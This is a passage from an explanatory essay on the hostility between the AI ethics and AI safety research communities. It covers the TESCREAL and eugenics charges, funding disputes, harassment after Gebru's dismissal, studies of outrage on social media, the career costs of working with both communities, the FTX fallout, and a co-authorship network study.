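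By then Gebru and Torres were working on a paper about the ideas behind artificial general intelligence (AGI). They kept having to explain that the same few people belonged to several overlapping movements, so they coined the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that machines will soon far surpass human intelligence), cosmism (the hope of settling and re-engineering the universe), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They popularised the term in 2023, and *First Monday* published the paper in April 2024. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* summarises the argument that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI are rooted in eugenics.

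### Criticism and delegitimization

Over three years, critics had moved from attacking a theory about future generations to attacking a funding network, and then the origins of a whole intellectual community. Objections to a group's origins or funders are harder to answer than objections to a theory, because they give the audience a reason to distrust whatever the group says in reply.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use the term "radical confrontation" for efforts that mainly try to discredit the other side. They don't think it is always harmful, since it can reveal whose evidence a field treats as authoritative. But they object to careless versions, such as attributing malign intent to the founders of AI safety or dismissing ethics research as "non-technical". They warn that such attacks drive away newcomers and crowd out mixed or uncertain positions.

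Attacks on someone's standing can also be justified. Most people can't check a claim about the dangers of a language model, so they have to decide whom to trust, and whether the speaker owns shares in the company that made it is relevant. Medical journals ask authors to declare such interests for this reason. A declared interest should make readers check the work more carefully, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong. These attacks are unjustified when people use them instead of checking the claim, or aim them at someone who doesn't have the interest or belief in question.

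### The eugenics charge

In the Truthdig conversation, Torres says that early twentieth-century eugenicists wanted to change the human population by controlling who had children, and that some also hoped to replace humanity with something superior. By the 1980s, genetic engineering and the prospect of nanotechnology seemed to offer faster methods than selective breeding, and modern transhumanism formed around them. Bostrom took part in the movement before he helped found longtermism. Gebru adds that Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "AGI", hoped to create beings that would no longer be human. They conclude that today's movement to build AGI has inherited eugenicists' prejudices, and that its members use talk of "safety" to escape accountability.

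The historical links are real, but an idea's origin is usually a poor guide to whether it is true. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical methods of correlation and regression, which AI ethics researchers use to measure discrimination. Nobody concludes that their findings are eugenic, because the methods work without Galton's beliefs about race and class. Likewise, the worry that people could lose control of a capable machine doesn't require any belief about which humans are superior, and Norbert Wiener raised it decades before the extropians.

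An idea's origins matter more if people still rely on its original premise. Eugenicists ranked people on a single scale of intelligence, and some descriptions of AGI extend that scale upwards to machines. A critic can fairly ask what supports the scale besides the tradition that produced it. A safety researcher could answer by dropping the scale, listing abilities such as writing software or breaking into computer networks, and asking what a system with all of them could do. The researcher could still argue for worrying about control, but might no longer be able to justify confident claims about a machine "a thousand times smarter" than a person.

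Ancestry can also help explain what a community tolerates. Bostrom's email is some evidence about the mailing list where he felt able to send it, but it has no bearing on whether his arguments on superintelligence are sound. It also gave Black researchers a reason to wonder how welcome they would be among people who admired him. Torres says that once one starts looking for discriminatory attitudes in these movements, "they show up everywhere". But a search for shocking examples will find some in any large collection of writing, so it can't show how common the attitudes are. A survey could measure that by asking members of these movements and similar people outside them the same questions about race, disability and intelligence.

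The argument becomes guilt by association when contact between two people is the only evidence that they share a belief. For example, Torres mentions that Bostrom's institute shared office space with the Centre for Effective Altruism. This shows that the two groups were close, but not that someone who joined effective altruism to buy malaria nets accepts transhumanism. Brennan mainly objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding all of them.

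Brennan sees some use in the acronym TESCREAL. It can help outsiders notice assumptions shared by the people it groups together, as long as outsiders don't mistake the group for a party with a common programme. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that our descendants could spread across the stars. Similarly, a medieval peasant would be struck more by the belief in elections that Republicans and Democrats share than by their disagreements.

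Torres replies, in effect, that doomers and accelerationists want the same utopia and differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. But that difference leads to opposite policies. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, which puts them closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen on the most urgent practical question. Torres could answer that someone who eventually wants a safe version of AGI is only a temporary ally. Still, Torres and Yudkowsky both want to stop the same research and have spent years on opposite sides, which their visions of the distant future explain better than their current proposals do.

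Brennan is less convincing on longtermism's dangers. Brennan observes that moral philosophers of every kind discuss repugnant thought experiments, and that most longtermists stop following their reasoning, or get off what they call "the crazy train", before it reaches atrocities. But Brennan concedes that they have no principled way of choosing where to stop, which is what worries Torres. Good habits may be enough protection in ordinary times, but we know less about how people would behave if they believed that extinction was a few years away and that they could prevent it.

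Brennan also ends up attacking Torres's standing. Torres has called for a halt to technological innovation and economic growth, and Brennan objects that this would kill many disabled people and premature babies who depend on technology, which is a fair criticism of the proposal. Brennan then says that Torres can dismiss these movements because Torres rejects technological progress completely. Even if that were true, it would not make the criticisms of longtermism wrong.

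The paper's best argument is about testing and has little to do with eugenics. Gebru and Torres point out that engineers test a product against a description of what it is for, which nobody can do for a system meant to do everything. They recommend building systems for defined tasks instead. Developers can still test a general model for particular dangerous abilities, but such tests cover only the dangers someone thought of. Many safety researchers would agree with much of this, but they are less likely to read it in a paper that traces their motives to eugenics.

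### Money and service to the companies

In its most careful form, Gebru's argument about money is that donors choose which questions get funding, researchers follow the funding, and after a few years many people in a field are working on what interests the donors. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Gebru cited a safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference that offered $100,000 for the best papers, an amount she said she had never seen in any academic discipline, and grants that paid effective altruists to recruit on university campuses. These are good examples because they show how money could have affected what young researchers chose to study.

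Gebru's list of billionaires is weaker. It includes Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who have funded a lot of safety work, but also Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, whom she connects to effective altruism partly through talks they gave at its conferences. The argument about funding also applies to AI ethics. Simonite notes that Google and Microsoft were the only corporate sponsors of the field's main workshop in 2016, and that companies hired many of the field's leading experts. Gebru was consistent about this, having urged academic conferences in 2020 to reconsider how much money they took from large companies.

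Part of Gebru's charge that AI safety serves the companies is that concern about catastrophe helped to create them and gave them a respectable reason to keep racing towards it. OpenAI's founders promised to build AGI that would benefit everyone, and in her account the company's 2020 language model, GPT-3, set off a race to build larger ones. Former OpenAI staff then founded Anthropic in the name of safety and raised $704 million, mostly from donors linked to effective altruism.

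People in AI safety can't easily dismiss this, because the founders' stated motives are on record. But it leaves out the companies' other motives. Google was using its language model BERT in search by October 2019, months before GPT-3, and an executive told reporters the advertising team must be using it too. A race would probably have begun without effective altruism, though perhaps later. Gebru also wrote that effective altruists considered AGI "likely inevitable" and simply wanted to make it beneficial. That describes some of them, but not Yudkowsky, whose proposal to stop AI research would end the companies' main projects.

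One commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the article dismissed such pieces as bad-faith attacks in "the language of wokeism". Another thought Gebru was wrong to say that investors had co-opted safety research. But this commenter listed the harms she cared about, including exploited workers and AI's carbon footprint, and suggested that effective altruists could best disprove her charge by working on them. The second reply was better because it proposed evidence that a critic could check.

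### The charges against AI ethics

The best-known attempt to discredit Gebru's research as politics came from outside AI safety. Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington, called "Stochastic Parrots" advocacy disguised as research, according to The Verge's *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google — then the harassers arrived* (2021). He was promoting a critique by Michael Lissack, a former Wall Street whistleblower. Lissack objected that the paper didn't state its standards of evaluation, discuss trade-offs properly or disclose rival hypotheses, and he thought Gebru and her co-authors should have labelled it a position paper.

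These are legitimate questions, and a fuller discussion of trade-offs might have improved the paper. But the paper reviewed earlier studies, so readers could check its 128 citations and judge for themselves. Gebru also said that she and her co-authors had sought comments from people who build large language models and people likely to disagree. The word "disguised" also implies dishonesty, which Lissack's objections don't support.

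Gebru told MIT Technology Review that the public needs to understand "the political nature of this work", and she rejects the idea that scientists should write as if they had no point of view. The disagreement is therefore about whether political commitment makes research unreliable. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial systems for detecting gender in photographs worked almost perfectly for white men but very badly for Black women. Their politics may have led them to study this, but anyone with the photographs could check the result, and IBM and Microsoft issued contrite statements. Political commitment can more easily influence a conclusion that is harder to check, such as the claim that a technology is inherently oppressive.

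People worried about extinction more often say that AI ethics deals with smaller harms. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, told CNN that the concerns of critics who had left before him were not as existentially serious as the possibility of machines taking over. This is an ordinary claim about priorities, and someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10% can hardly avoid making it. It becomes an attack on legitimacy when people infer from it that those who study smaller harms are less serious or less able.

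Ethics researchers can reply that a harm's size isn't the only reason to study it. Google's treatment of "Stochastic Parrots" is an example. A company that tries to suppress a paper on bias and energy use might also suppress one showing that its model was dangerous. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained internally that company lawyers had played down the problems reported in another paper on language models, and compared the intervention to Big Brother. People in AI safety who rely on companies to report alarming test results therefore had a stake in the dispute, even if they thought the harms described in "Stochastic Parrots" were minor.

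The charge that ethics researchers are hostile to inquiry also came mostly from outside AI safety. When NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, began rejecting some papers after ethics reviews, Domingos objected and asked how it would guard against ideological bias. That is a reasonable question about any process that lets reviewers block research on moral grounds. In the argument that followed, another researcher published a list of people who had liked Domingos's posts, then withdrew it and apologised. An unnamed Google employee told Simonite that some colleagues avoided certain technical subjects because they feared Gebru would draw them into arguments about race and gender.

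These examples show that some people suffered socially for disagreeing. Gebru answered complaints about cancel culture by asking who had been fired. Her own case is the clearest one here of an institution stopping someone's research. Informal pressure may still be harmful, especially to a student who depends on the goodwill of senior people, but ethics researchers were not the only people with the power to silence others, or even the main ones.

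### What social media rewards

Many readers probably saw these arguments on Twitter, in links, screenshots and posts too short for many qualifications. Researchers may write there for colleagues, but opponents and strangers read the posts too. A joke about doomsday that colleagues take as shorthand for a long argument can look like contempt to the people it mocks.

Research on political posts suggests that hostility also spreads well. In *Emotion Shapes the Diffusion of Moralized Content in Social Networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 Twitter messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "evil", was associated with about 20% more sharing. The effect was stronger among people of the same political leaning than between opponents, so outraged posts mostly reached readers who already agreed.

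Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group Animosity Drives Engagement on Social Media*, studied more than 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts from American news organisations and members of Congress. With each word referring to the opposing political side, the odds that someone would share the post rose 67%. On average, this effect was almost seven times as strong as that of moral-emotional language.

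Both studies are observational, and people may share posts about the other party because they contain important news rather than because they enjoy the attack. *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn, 2021) challenged the result on moral-emotional words. A model based on those words predicted sharing no better than a deliberately absurd one based on the letters X, Y and Z, so the exact 20% figure is doubtful. The finding about the other side is less vulnerable to this criticism because the effect was much larger, but nobody has shown that it holds for a dispute among AI researchers.

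Social media can make a small number of people look like a whole community. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active 10% of American adults on Twitter wrote 80% of the tweets by American adults. Brady and colleagues (2023) asked people how outraged they had felt when they posted about politics, then showed the posts to others, who tended to see more outrage than the writers reported. Someone who learns about the AI ethics or AI safety community mainly from Twitter could therefore overestimate how many of its members are hostile and how angry they are.

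The campaign against Gebru shows how few people are needed to attack someone's legitimacy in public. Lissack posted about 2,000 times in the 17 days he was active, mostly about her dismissal. Domingos had written in the magazine *Quillette* that people could beat "the cancel crowd" by goading its members into overreaching and by mocking them. When Gebru, under sustained attack, eventually swore at him, he presented her reply as an example of how AI ethicists speak to fellow computer scientists.

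No one seems to have published a count of hostile posts between the AI ethics and AI safety communities, though such a study would be feasible. Researchers could collect posts about each community by people who have published in the other, hide the names, and ask readers from neither community to separate criticism of claims from attacks on people. They could then see how many people wrote most of the attacks, and whether those posts spread further than polite ones.

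### Whether the hostility ran mainly one way

People in AI safety often say that the hostility runs mainly from AI ethics to them. Prominent published attacks give this some support. Gebru's article and the TESCREAL paper question the motives or moral character of people in AI safety as a group, and it is hard to name an equally well-known essay in which a safety researcher does the same to people in AI ethics. Yudkowsky also questioned motives when he guessed that people studying bias were trying to end work on extinction, but that was a remark to a journalist.

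Ethics researchers can reply that they had been under attack for years. In the months after Gebru's dismissal, people using anonymous accounts told her to go back to Africa or said Google had hired her only because she was Black. The Verge reports that some of them claimed to work at Google, and that Google denied employing two of those who did. Lissack wrote to Gebru's colleagues and reported Bender to her university for research misconduct. Dean did not publicly condemn Lissack's behaviour until March 2021, and Gebru thought his silence had helped the harassers.

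This abuse was serious, but it doesn't show that AI safety people were hostile. The Verge doesn't connect any of the harassers with AI safety. Domingos's quarrels were about ethics reviews and campus politics, and Lissack was not an AI expert. The abuse may still have affected relations with the AI safety community. After months of attacks from strangers who said her work wasn't science, a researcher could easily hear the same contempt when a safety researcher called bias a lesser problem.

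Critics of AI safety have faced abuse too. Torres has received death threats. Brennan condemns them but argues that one person in ten thousand is enough to produce them, and that the other 9,999 are not to blame. Brennan is right about blame, but the threats can still frighten critics into silence, so the majority has a reason to condemn them publicly and promptly. Brennan also says that no significant thinker in the movements Torres criticises supports harassment. Ethics researchers should likewise be presumed not to support abusive people who claim to be on their side.

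The lack of prominent attacks by safety researchers is also weaker evidence of goodwill than it looks. The EA Forum commenter who complained of wokeism advised against answering such articles, arguing that effective altruists' time was valuable and that careful readers wouldn't believe the articles anyway. Someone who thinks this way could have a low opinion of the other side without publishing anything hostile. Social identity theory gives another reason for an imbalance, since a group that thinks its rival's rise is undeserved has more to gain from attacking it publicly. By 2022 many ethics researchers thought AI safety's rise was undeserved.

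Gebru and Torres wrote most of the prominent attacks on AI safety described here, and Torres came to the dispute from longtermism, not AI ethics. Their work was influential, but we can infer little from it about the hundreds of people who publish at FAccT each year, many of whom may never have written about longtermism. The evidence suggests that a few well-known critics attacked AI safety in print more often and more harshly than members of the AI safety community attacked AI ethics. It is still unknown whether the two communities as a whole differed in hostility.

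## What it cost to work with both sides

Most researchers took no part in these public arguments, but anyone considering a paper with someone from the other community could read them and wonder how colleagues would react. Some probably dropped the idea. Such decisions go unrecorded, so the disadvantages of working with both sides are much harder to establish than the attacks themselves. Nobody appears to have measured them directly. We have only theory from other fields, a few researchers' accounts of their own experience, and a survey on a related question.

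### How hostility deters people who were never attacked

In *Stigma* (1963), the sociologist Erving Goffman observed that a person's bad reputation spreads to those close to them, such as the daughter of a former convict. People therefore tend to avoid or end such relationships. This stigma by association can work without any personal dislike. An AI ethics researcher might think well of a colleague in AI safety and still turn down a joint project because a future reviewer might think badly of them both.

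Another sociologist, Ezra Zuckerman, found a penalty that doesn't require anyone to be hostile. In *The Categorical Imperative* (1999), he found that American public companies tended to trade at a discount if the stock analysts who specialised in their industries did not cover them. He argued that audiences first discard candidates that don't fit a category they recognise, then compare the rest on merit. A hiring committee with no grudge against either community could do the same to a researcher with papers on both deceptive AI systems and welfare fraud algorithms, simply because its members didn't know which job the researcher was suited to.

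Someone worried about stigma can leave a co-author or a grant off a CV, but that won't help if the work is hard to classify. The penalty for hard-to-classify work should shrink once the combination of the two fields has its own name and conferences, as "sociotechnical AI safety" is beginning to, while stigma can last as long as people dislike the group a researcher is associated with.

A few hostile evaluators could matter a lot, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that 5% of evaluators would veto someone for a link to the other camp, and that a young researcher needs the approval of ten evaluators who decide independently. These might be a supervisor, three peer reviewers, two grant-makers and four members of a hiring committee. The chance that none of them vetoes the researcher over the link is 0.95^10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance of at least one veto.

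The result depends on needing all ten approvals. A 5% veto rate would barely affect someone who applies for ten jobs and needs only one. The result also depends on the evaluators deciding independently, which is doubtful in a small community where people hire their acquaintances. If all ten always agreed, the chance of a veto would fall to 5%, but any candidate who was vetoed would be rejected by all ten.

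People are deterred by the veto rate they expect, which could be far higher than the true rate. If each of ten evaluators has a 1% chance of vetoing a researcher, the chance of at least one veto is just under 10%. A researcher who knows the other side's critics mainly from Twitter, where readers tend to overestimate how outraged writers are, might guess 5% and act as if the chance of at least one veto were 40%. Students are likely to be more easily deterred than professors because they have more evaluations left to pass.

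### Accounts by researchers who crossed

Jess Whittlestone has spent much of her career between the two communities and seems to have done well. She wrote dozens of articles for 80,000 Hours in its early years, took a doctorate in behavioural science and then moved to Cambridge. *Meet the Researcher* (2021), an interview published by the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), introduces her as working on AI ethics and policy, focusing on what people can do now to make AI safe in the long term. TIME later profiled her as head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. It described two camps that differ over how powerful AI will be and whether AI companies are acting in good faith, and said she fitted neither. Fitting neither may be an advantage in a job advising governments, so Zuckerman's penalty doesn't apply everywhere.

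Personal trust also helped her. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, which distributes effective altruists' donations, awarded $75,080 for a year of her work at Cambridge, including research on the links between short-term and long-term AI policy. The fund's members knew her and trusted her judgement, but were more hesitant about the Cambridge centre that would employ her. The member who wrote up the grant thought that reputation, publicity and politics motivated much of what people called AI "ethics". An ethics researcher whom nobody at the fund knew might have had a harder time getting the same proposal funded.

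Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a Cambridge programme on AI strategy, safety and governance, gives the clearest account of being discouraged from speaking up. Posting on the EA Forum as Sean_o_h, he joined a discussion of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Nick Bostrom founded and that closed in 2024. Ó hÉigeartaigh had worked there for four years and thought bad administration was partly to blame for its troubles with the university. By his account, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that Ó hÉigeartaigh was not to be trusted and that his career's work had been bad for the world. Ó hÉigeartaigh found this very upsetting and said he would post less on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and be "more hesitant to be critical of EA/LW sacred cows".

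The quarrel was about how to run an institute, so he wasn't being punished for working with AI ethics researchers. But it is a documented case of someone deciding to say less after a personal attack, and he warned that others with social anxiety might react the same way. He later put the episode down partly to his own temperament. The effect on him was limited, and he went on to write a long criticism of 80,000 Hours for steering inexperienced people towards jobs at AI companies.

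Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has written papers with the ethicist Stephen Cave, describes having much the same conversation with both communities. He tells safety researchers that only some people in AI ethics are hostile. He tells colleagues in AI ethics that a few safety people will always consider work on bias a waste of time, and that they needn't convince everyone. This takes time and patience, though he doesn't say he has lost a job or a grant over it.

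Colleagues can also have good reason to object that a collaboration lends a company respectability. Ó hÉigeartaigh worked with OpenAI researchers on a report about trustworthy AI development, which made him trust the company more. He now thinks that academics like him probably made OpenAI look more trustworthy by putting their names on the report. At the time, OpenAI's leaders were writing contracts that could strip departing employees of their equity if they criticised the company, and the researchers he worked with didn't know.

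Two scholars who criticised their own community in a 2021 paper on existential risk research said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. Senior people had told them privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could end their chances of funding from the movement's donors, though the two didn't know whether this was true. When the paper came out, the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, offered to fund or otherwise support more work of that kind. Other effective altruists thanked the two in private but asked not to be named because they feared the donors' reaction.

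David Krueger's account is mainly about academics' low opinion of alignment research. He has also relayed that opinion to the people it concerns, in a LessWrong post that Transformer quotes. He wrote that unsupported claims on the site lead some established researchers to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little but feel sure of themselves. Krueger is still a prominent alignment researcher, so criticising LessWrong on LessWrong does not always ruin a reputation there.

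Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, writes about the division in general terms rather than from personal experience. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not test their warning that hostile exchanges drive newcomers away, and they say that studying the communities themselves would require anthropological or sociological research. They also describe low-risk ways to work near the other community, such as attending the same conference but staying on their own panels, or splitting a project so that one group handles fairness and the other alignment. These arrangements avoid conflict, but problems that need both kinds of expertise can go unstudied.

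Deborah Raji and Seth Lazar have both done research that spans AI ethics and AI safety. Raji and Roel Dobbe used real accidents to re-examine the safety field's early technical agenda, and Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued for a broader kind of safety research. Neither work is about its authors' careers. Although Lazar has argued for safety research, some effective altruists have dismissed him online as an opponent or a competitor for funding. Ó hÉigeartaigh, however, thought Lazar's exchanges with Whittlestone had been productive.

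Nearly all of these people have secure positions and are still working. A student who lost a supervisor over a collaboration would risk more by describing it in public, so published accounts probably leave out the worst cases. They also leave out people who expected trouble for working with both sides but had none, since they had nothing to report.

### The FTX collapse and distance from effective altruism

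A link to effective altruism became much more embarrassing within a few days in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. A jury convicted him of fraud a year later. He had been the movement's most famous donor, and about $500 million of FTX money had gone into Anthropic. Most safety researchers had nothing to do with his business, but many depended on the movement for grants, friends or training.

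Funders had a sensible reason to pay more attention to people's associates. Open Philanthropy had no formal relationship with FTX, but one of its senior figures later wished he had considered distancing it from Bankman-Fried, and thought it might be wise to become more conservative about whom it funded and associated with. Such caution can protect a funder from another fraud, but it can also count against honest applicants because of whom they know.

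Many effective altruists began to call themselves "EA adjacent". In the essay *EA Adjacency as FTX Trauma*, the EA Forum member Mjreard blamed this on the shock of the FTX scandal and an exaggerated fear of guilt by association. The main examples were public remarks by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the company, which Mjreard considered evasive about their ties to the movement. Mjreard thought such answers did more harm than the truth, since people who ask usually know about the connection already. A reader replied that Askell's website displays her membership of Giving What We Can, a group whose members pledge part of their income to charity, which suggests she wasn't hiding the connection.

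Other readers offered different explanations. One had left the movement because its leaders seemed to tolerate racist and far-right ideas, and suspected that others felt betrayed by how leaders had handled FTX. Another thought people at Anthropic disagreed with effective altruists who still want to debate whether anyone can safely try to build AGI, since the company is already trying. Several pointed out that outsiders can't tell the movement's factions apart, so a member might hesitate to claim the label, much as a liberal Episcopalian might hesitate to say "I'm a Christian" to someone who has only heard of Mormons.

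Some people began distancing themselves from effective altruism before the FTX scandal. One reader recalled that many people in Britain who worked on the movement's causes, including the reader, already avoided the label before 2020. Press coverage also linked effective altruism to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, so the later distancing can't all be attributed to FTX. A yearly count of how people described themselves would help, but nobody seems to have made one.

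Asking people for their reasons might not settle the question either. One reader who sometimes described themselves as "EA adjacent" listed several possible motives, including worries about future jobs and a wish to be more persuasive, and couldn't tell which was real. They suspected that effective altruism's low status in some circles mattered more than the flattering explanations.

People may also stop calling themselves effective altruists because they want to build organisations and political alliances on a scale that doesn't suit a niche ideology. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay reposted on the EA Forum, describes former effective altruists who, for this reason, now identify only as people working on AI safety. On this account, many would have dropped the label even if Bankman-Fried had been honest.

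Distancing from effective altruism could make it easier to work across the two communities. An ethics researcher who would never join a project run by effective altruists might join one run by people who work on AI safety and declare no other allegiance. If those people turn out to have played down their past in effective altruism, though, the ethics researcher may feel deceived and have to explain the connection to colleagues. Mjreard also saw a free-rider problem, in which each person who drops the label protects their own reputation but leaves more of the stigma on those who keep it.

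### What Bo and colleagues found

Bo and colleagues asked researchers what holds them back in research with human participants. They didn't ask about working with the other community. They surveyed 93 people and interviewed 17 of them, recruiting mainly from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which attracts people from both communities. Among those surveyed, 32 did mainly technical work, 26 sociotechnical, 25 governance and 10 normative work, such as moral philosophy.

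Respondents rated how much each of 12 barriers had affected their research with human participants, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). The table gives the averages for eight of them.

| Barrier | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 |
| Impact on publication | 1.0 |
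| Complying with research ethics rules | 1.0 |
| Impact on career | 0.93 |

Impact on career ranked last of the 12 items rated, but the ratings don't measure the career risk of working with both communities. A safety researcher can run an experiment on chatbot users without meeting anyone from AI ethics, and an ethics researcher can work with a safety team on a purely computational test.

Even for research with human participants, a low average can hide serious trouble for a minority. An average of 0.93 could mean that about 23% of respondents gave the highest rating, 4, and everyone else gave 0. The real answers were probably less extreme, but Bo and colleagues say that career pressures were acute for particular people. The survey also missed anyone who had already left the field because of such pressures.

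The interviews give a better idea of how the pressures work. The woman who feared being seen as doing "'woman' research" was a student who wanted her colleagues to accept her as a theorist. She said that empirical methods had little prestige in her group and that her two fields published in incompatible ways. Her difficulty combines both mechanisms, since her work would have been hard to classify and she expected the low prestige of empirical methods and her colleagues' ideas about women to reinforce each other.

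A doctoral student with sociotechnical interests had an adviser who only wanted to improve benchmark scores and reach AGI. The student planned to "shoehorn in" the important questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Goffman called this kind of concealment "passing". It may protect the student, but it also makes the adviser's view look more widely shared than it is. Another interviewee suggested a milder form, in which researchers who study how people use computers would change their vocabulary to appeal to the AI safety community.

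One governance researcher said that even at IASEAI, which is meant for everyone, the safety groups "have money and presence". Another interviewee thought the conference's attempts to bring the communities together had been superficial that year. If the safety groups do have more money, an ethics researcher has a financial reason to work with them, and colleagues may suspect the researcher of doing so for the money. A safety researcher who works with ethics groups would be less likely to face that suspicion but might have to give up resources. There were too few interviews to show whether either happens often, and people already interested in research with human participants were more likely to volunteer.

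### Time, money and places to publish

Practical obstacles could explain much of the reluctance, even if nobody feared for their reputation. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees described a colleague who was tired of a large study with human participants and wanted to go back to building benchmarks, which takes a few months. Another estimated that fieldwork with outside partners can take ten times as long and produce a smaller study. Safety researchers using these methods may also need ethics approval, and some companies and non-profits have nobody who can grant it. One non-profit gets around this by funding fellowships for university students.

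Finding the right person is also a problem. A philosopher told Bo and colleagues that it isn't easy to connect experts on human-centred AI with people who want to learn from them, and some students resorted to writing to strangers. People who already have the contacts may not have the time, and overwork would be enough to explain why one of them declined a joint project. Ó hÉigeartaigh sees the same few academics and campaigners on every international working group, all exhausted and fitting the work around teaching and fundraising.

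Reputation still affects some of these obstacles. People find time for work that earns credit, so those who say they are too busy may partly mean that their department wouldn't value the work. Funders also decide who gets money according to which research they consider serious. Bo and colleagues point out that grant programmes such as OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project mainly asked for technical work, which can discourage people from writing other proposals. But an interviewee who reviews grants saw funders becoming more open to sociotechnical research.

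The ordinary obstacles probably matter more for most researchers, because every joint project takes time, but only some evaluators would hold one against a researcher. Reputation is more likely to be decisive for a junior researcher whose potential partner is well known and widely disliked. The two explanations also predict different behaviour, since people who lack time should refuse to read a draft as readily as they refuse to write a paper, while those who fear for their reputation should be willing to help anonymously, like the effective altruists who thanked the two critics in private.

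### How to measure the cost

An experiment could test how evaluators treat people who work with both communities. Researchers would recruit people from each community who review papers, award grants or hire, and show each evaluator ten fictional candidates. The candidates would differ at random in many ways, so that evaluators couldn't easily guess the purpose. Some would have a co-author or a fellowship from the other community but do conventional research. Others would combine both communities' topics without having any such link. If evaluators rejected candidates more often because of the link, that would indicate stigma by association. If they did so because of the combined research, that would indicate a category penalty.

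The study would have to be fairly large. Suppose evaluators normally reject 20% of candidates and a link to the other community raises this to 25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the researchers would need about 1,100 decisions on candidates with the link and another 1,100 on candidates without it. If each evaluator made ten decisions, the study would need about 220 evaluators, more than twice as many people as Bo and colleagues surveyed. Detecting a penalty of one percentage point would take more than twenty times as many decisions.

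Evaluators may be kinder to fictional candidates than to real ones, so it would help to study real careers too. Researchers could use the co-authorship records behind *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* to find people who had written a first paper with someone from the other community. They could then compare these people's later jobs, grants and co-authors with those of similar people who had not. This would miss anyone who was too worried to write the first paper. To estimate how many such people there are, they could survey researchers about joint projects they had decided against, and why.

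The same survey could ask respondents to predict the experiment's result. If they expected a penalty of five percentage points for a link to the other community and the actual penalty was one point, most of the deterrent would come from a mistaken belief, and publishing the true figure might change some people's minds.

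## What the record of collaboration shows

Joint projects that people decided against leave no record, but published papers list the people who did work together. In December 2025, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller used these lists to measure how separate AI ethics and AI safety research have become. Their main result, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, is that more than 80% of collaborations stay within one field or the other. The separation is probably real, but this figure exaggerates it, and hostility is only one of several possible causes of the separation.

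### How Roytburg and Miller labelled papers and people

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, including FAccT, AIES, large machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, and the main meetings on language technology. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, which reduced the collection to 11,831 papers. They then had a language model read the titles and abstracts and discard papers that weren't mainly about either field. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

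Roytburg and Miller labeled a paper safety if it matched only safety keywords, ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. They labeled each author by combining the scores of all that author's papers, so a single paper from the other field made an author mixed. For the network analysis, they kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed |
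|---|---|---|---|
| Papers (6,442) | 44.6% | 45.9% | 9.5% |
| Authors with two or more papers (4,564) | 27.0% | 22.0% | 51.0% |

Just over half of the authors with more than one paper were mixed, meaning they had used the vocabulary of both fields, which suggests that the two communities are not closed camps. Authors do specialise, though, because this share is lower than chance would produce. If authors with two papers had drawn both at random from the collection, about 59% would have been mixed, and the share would have been higher among authors with more papers.

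Labels based on vocabulary also sort people by topic, and only loosely by community. A paper about explaining loan refusals to applicants could count as safety because "explainability" is on the safety list, and a paper about regulating very powerful systems could count as ethics because "AI governance" is on the ethics list. A third of the papers came from language technology conferences and only about a fifth from FAccT and AIES. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the AI safety community's work first appears. Many of their "safety" authors are probably machine learning academics who study robustness or jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and have never posted on LessWrong.

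### Homophily in a small network

In a hypothetical example, each of four safety researchers has written a paper with each of the other three, which makes six ties. Four ethics researchers have four ties among themselves, and two more ties connect the groups. Homophily, the share of ties that join authors of the same category, is 10 out of 12, or 83%. A single community's figure counts only ties that involve its members, so it is 6 out of 8 (75%) for safety and 4 out of 6 (67%) for ethics. Both are lower than the overall figure because the two ties between the groups are included in each community's total but counted only once in the overall total.

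The real results are similar. Roytburg and Miller report homophily of 83.1% overall, 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. The overall figure is well above chance. In the small network, random labels would match on about 43% of ties, because each researcher shares a label with three of the other seven. In the real one, the published percentages imply that random labels would match on about half. Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the labels repeatedly and almost never got homophily as high as they had observed.

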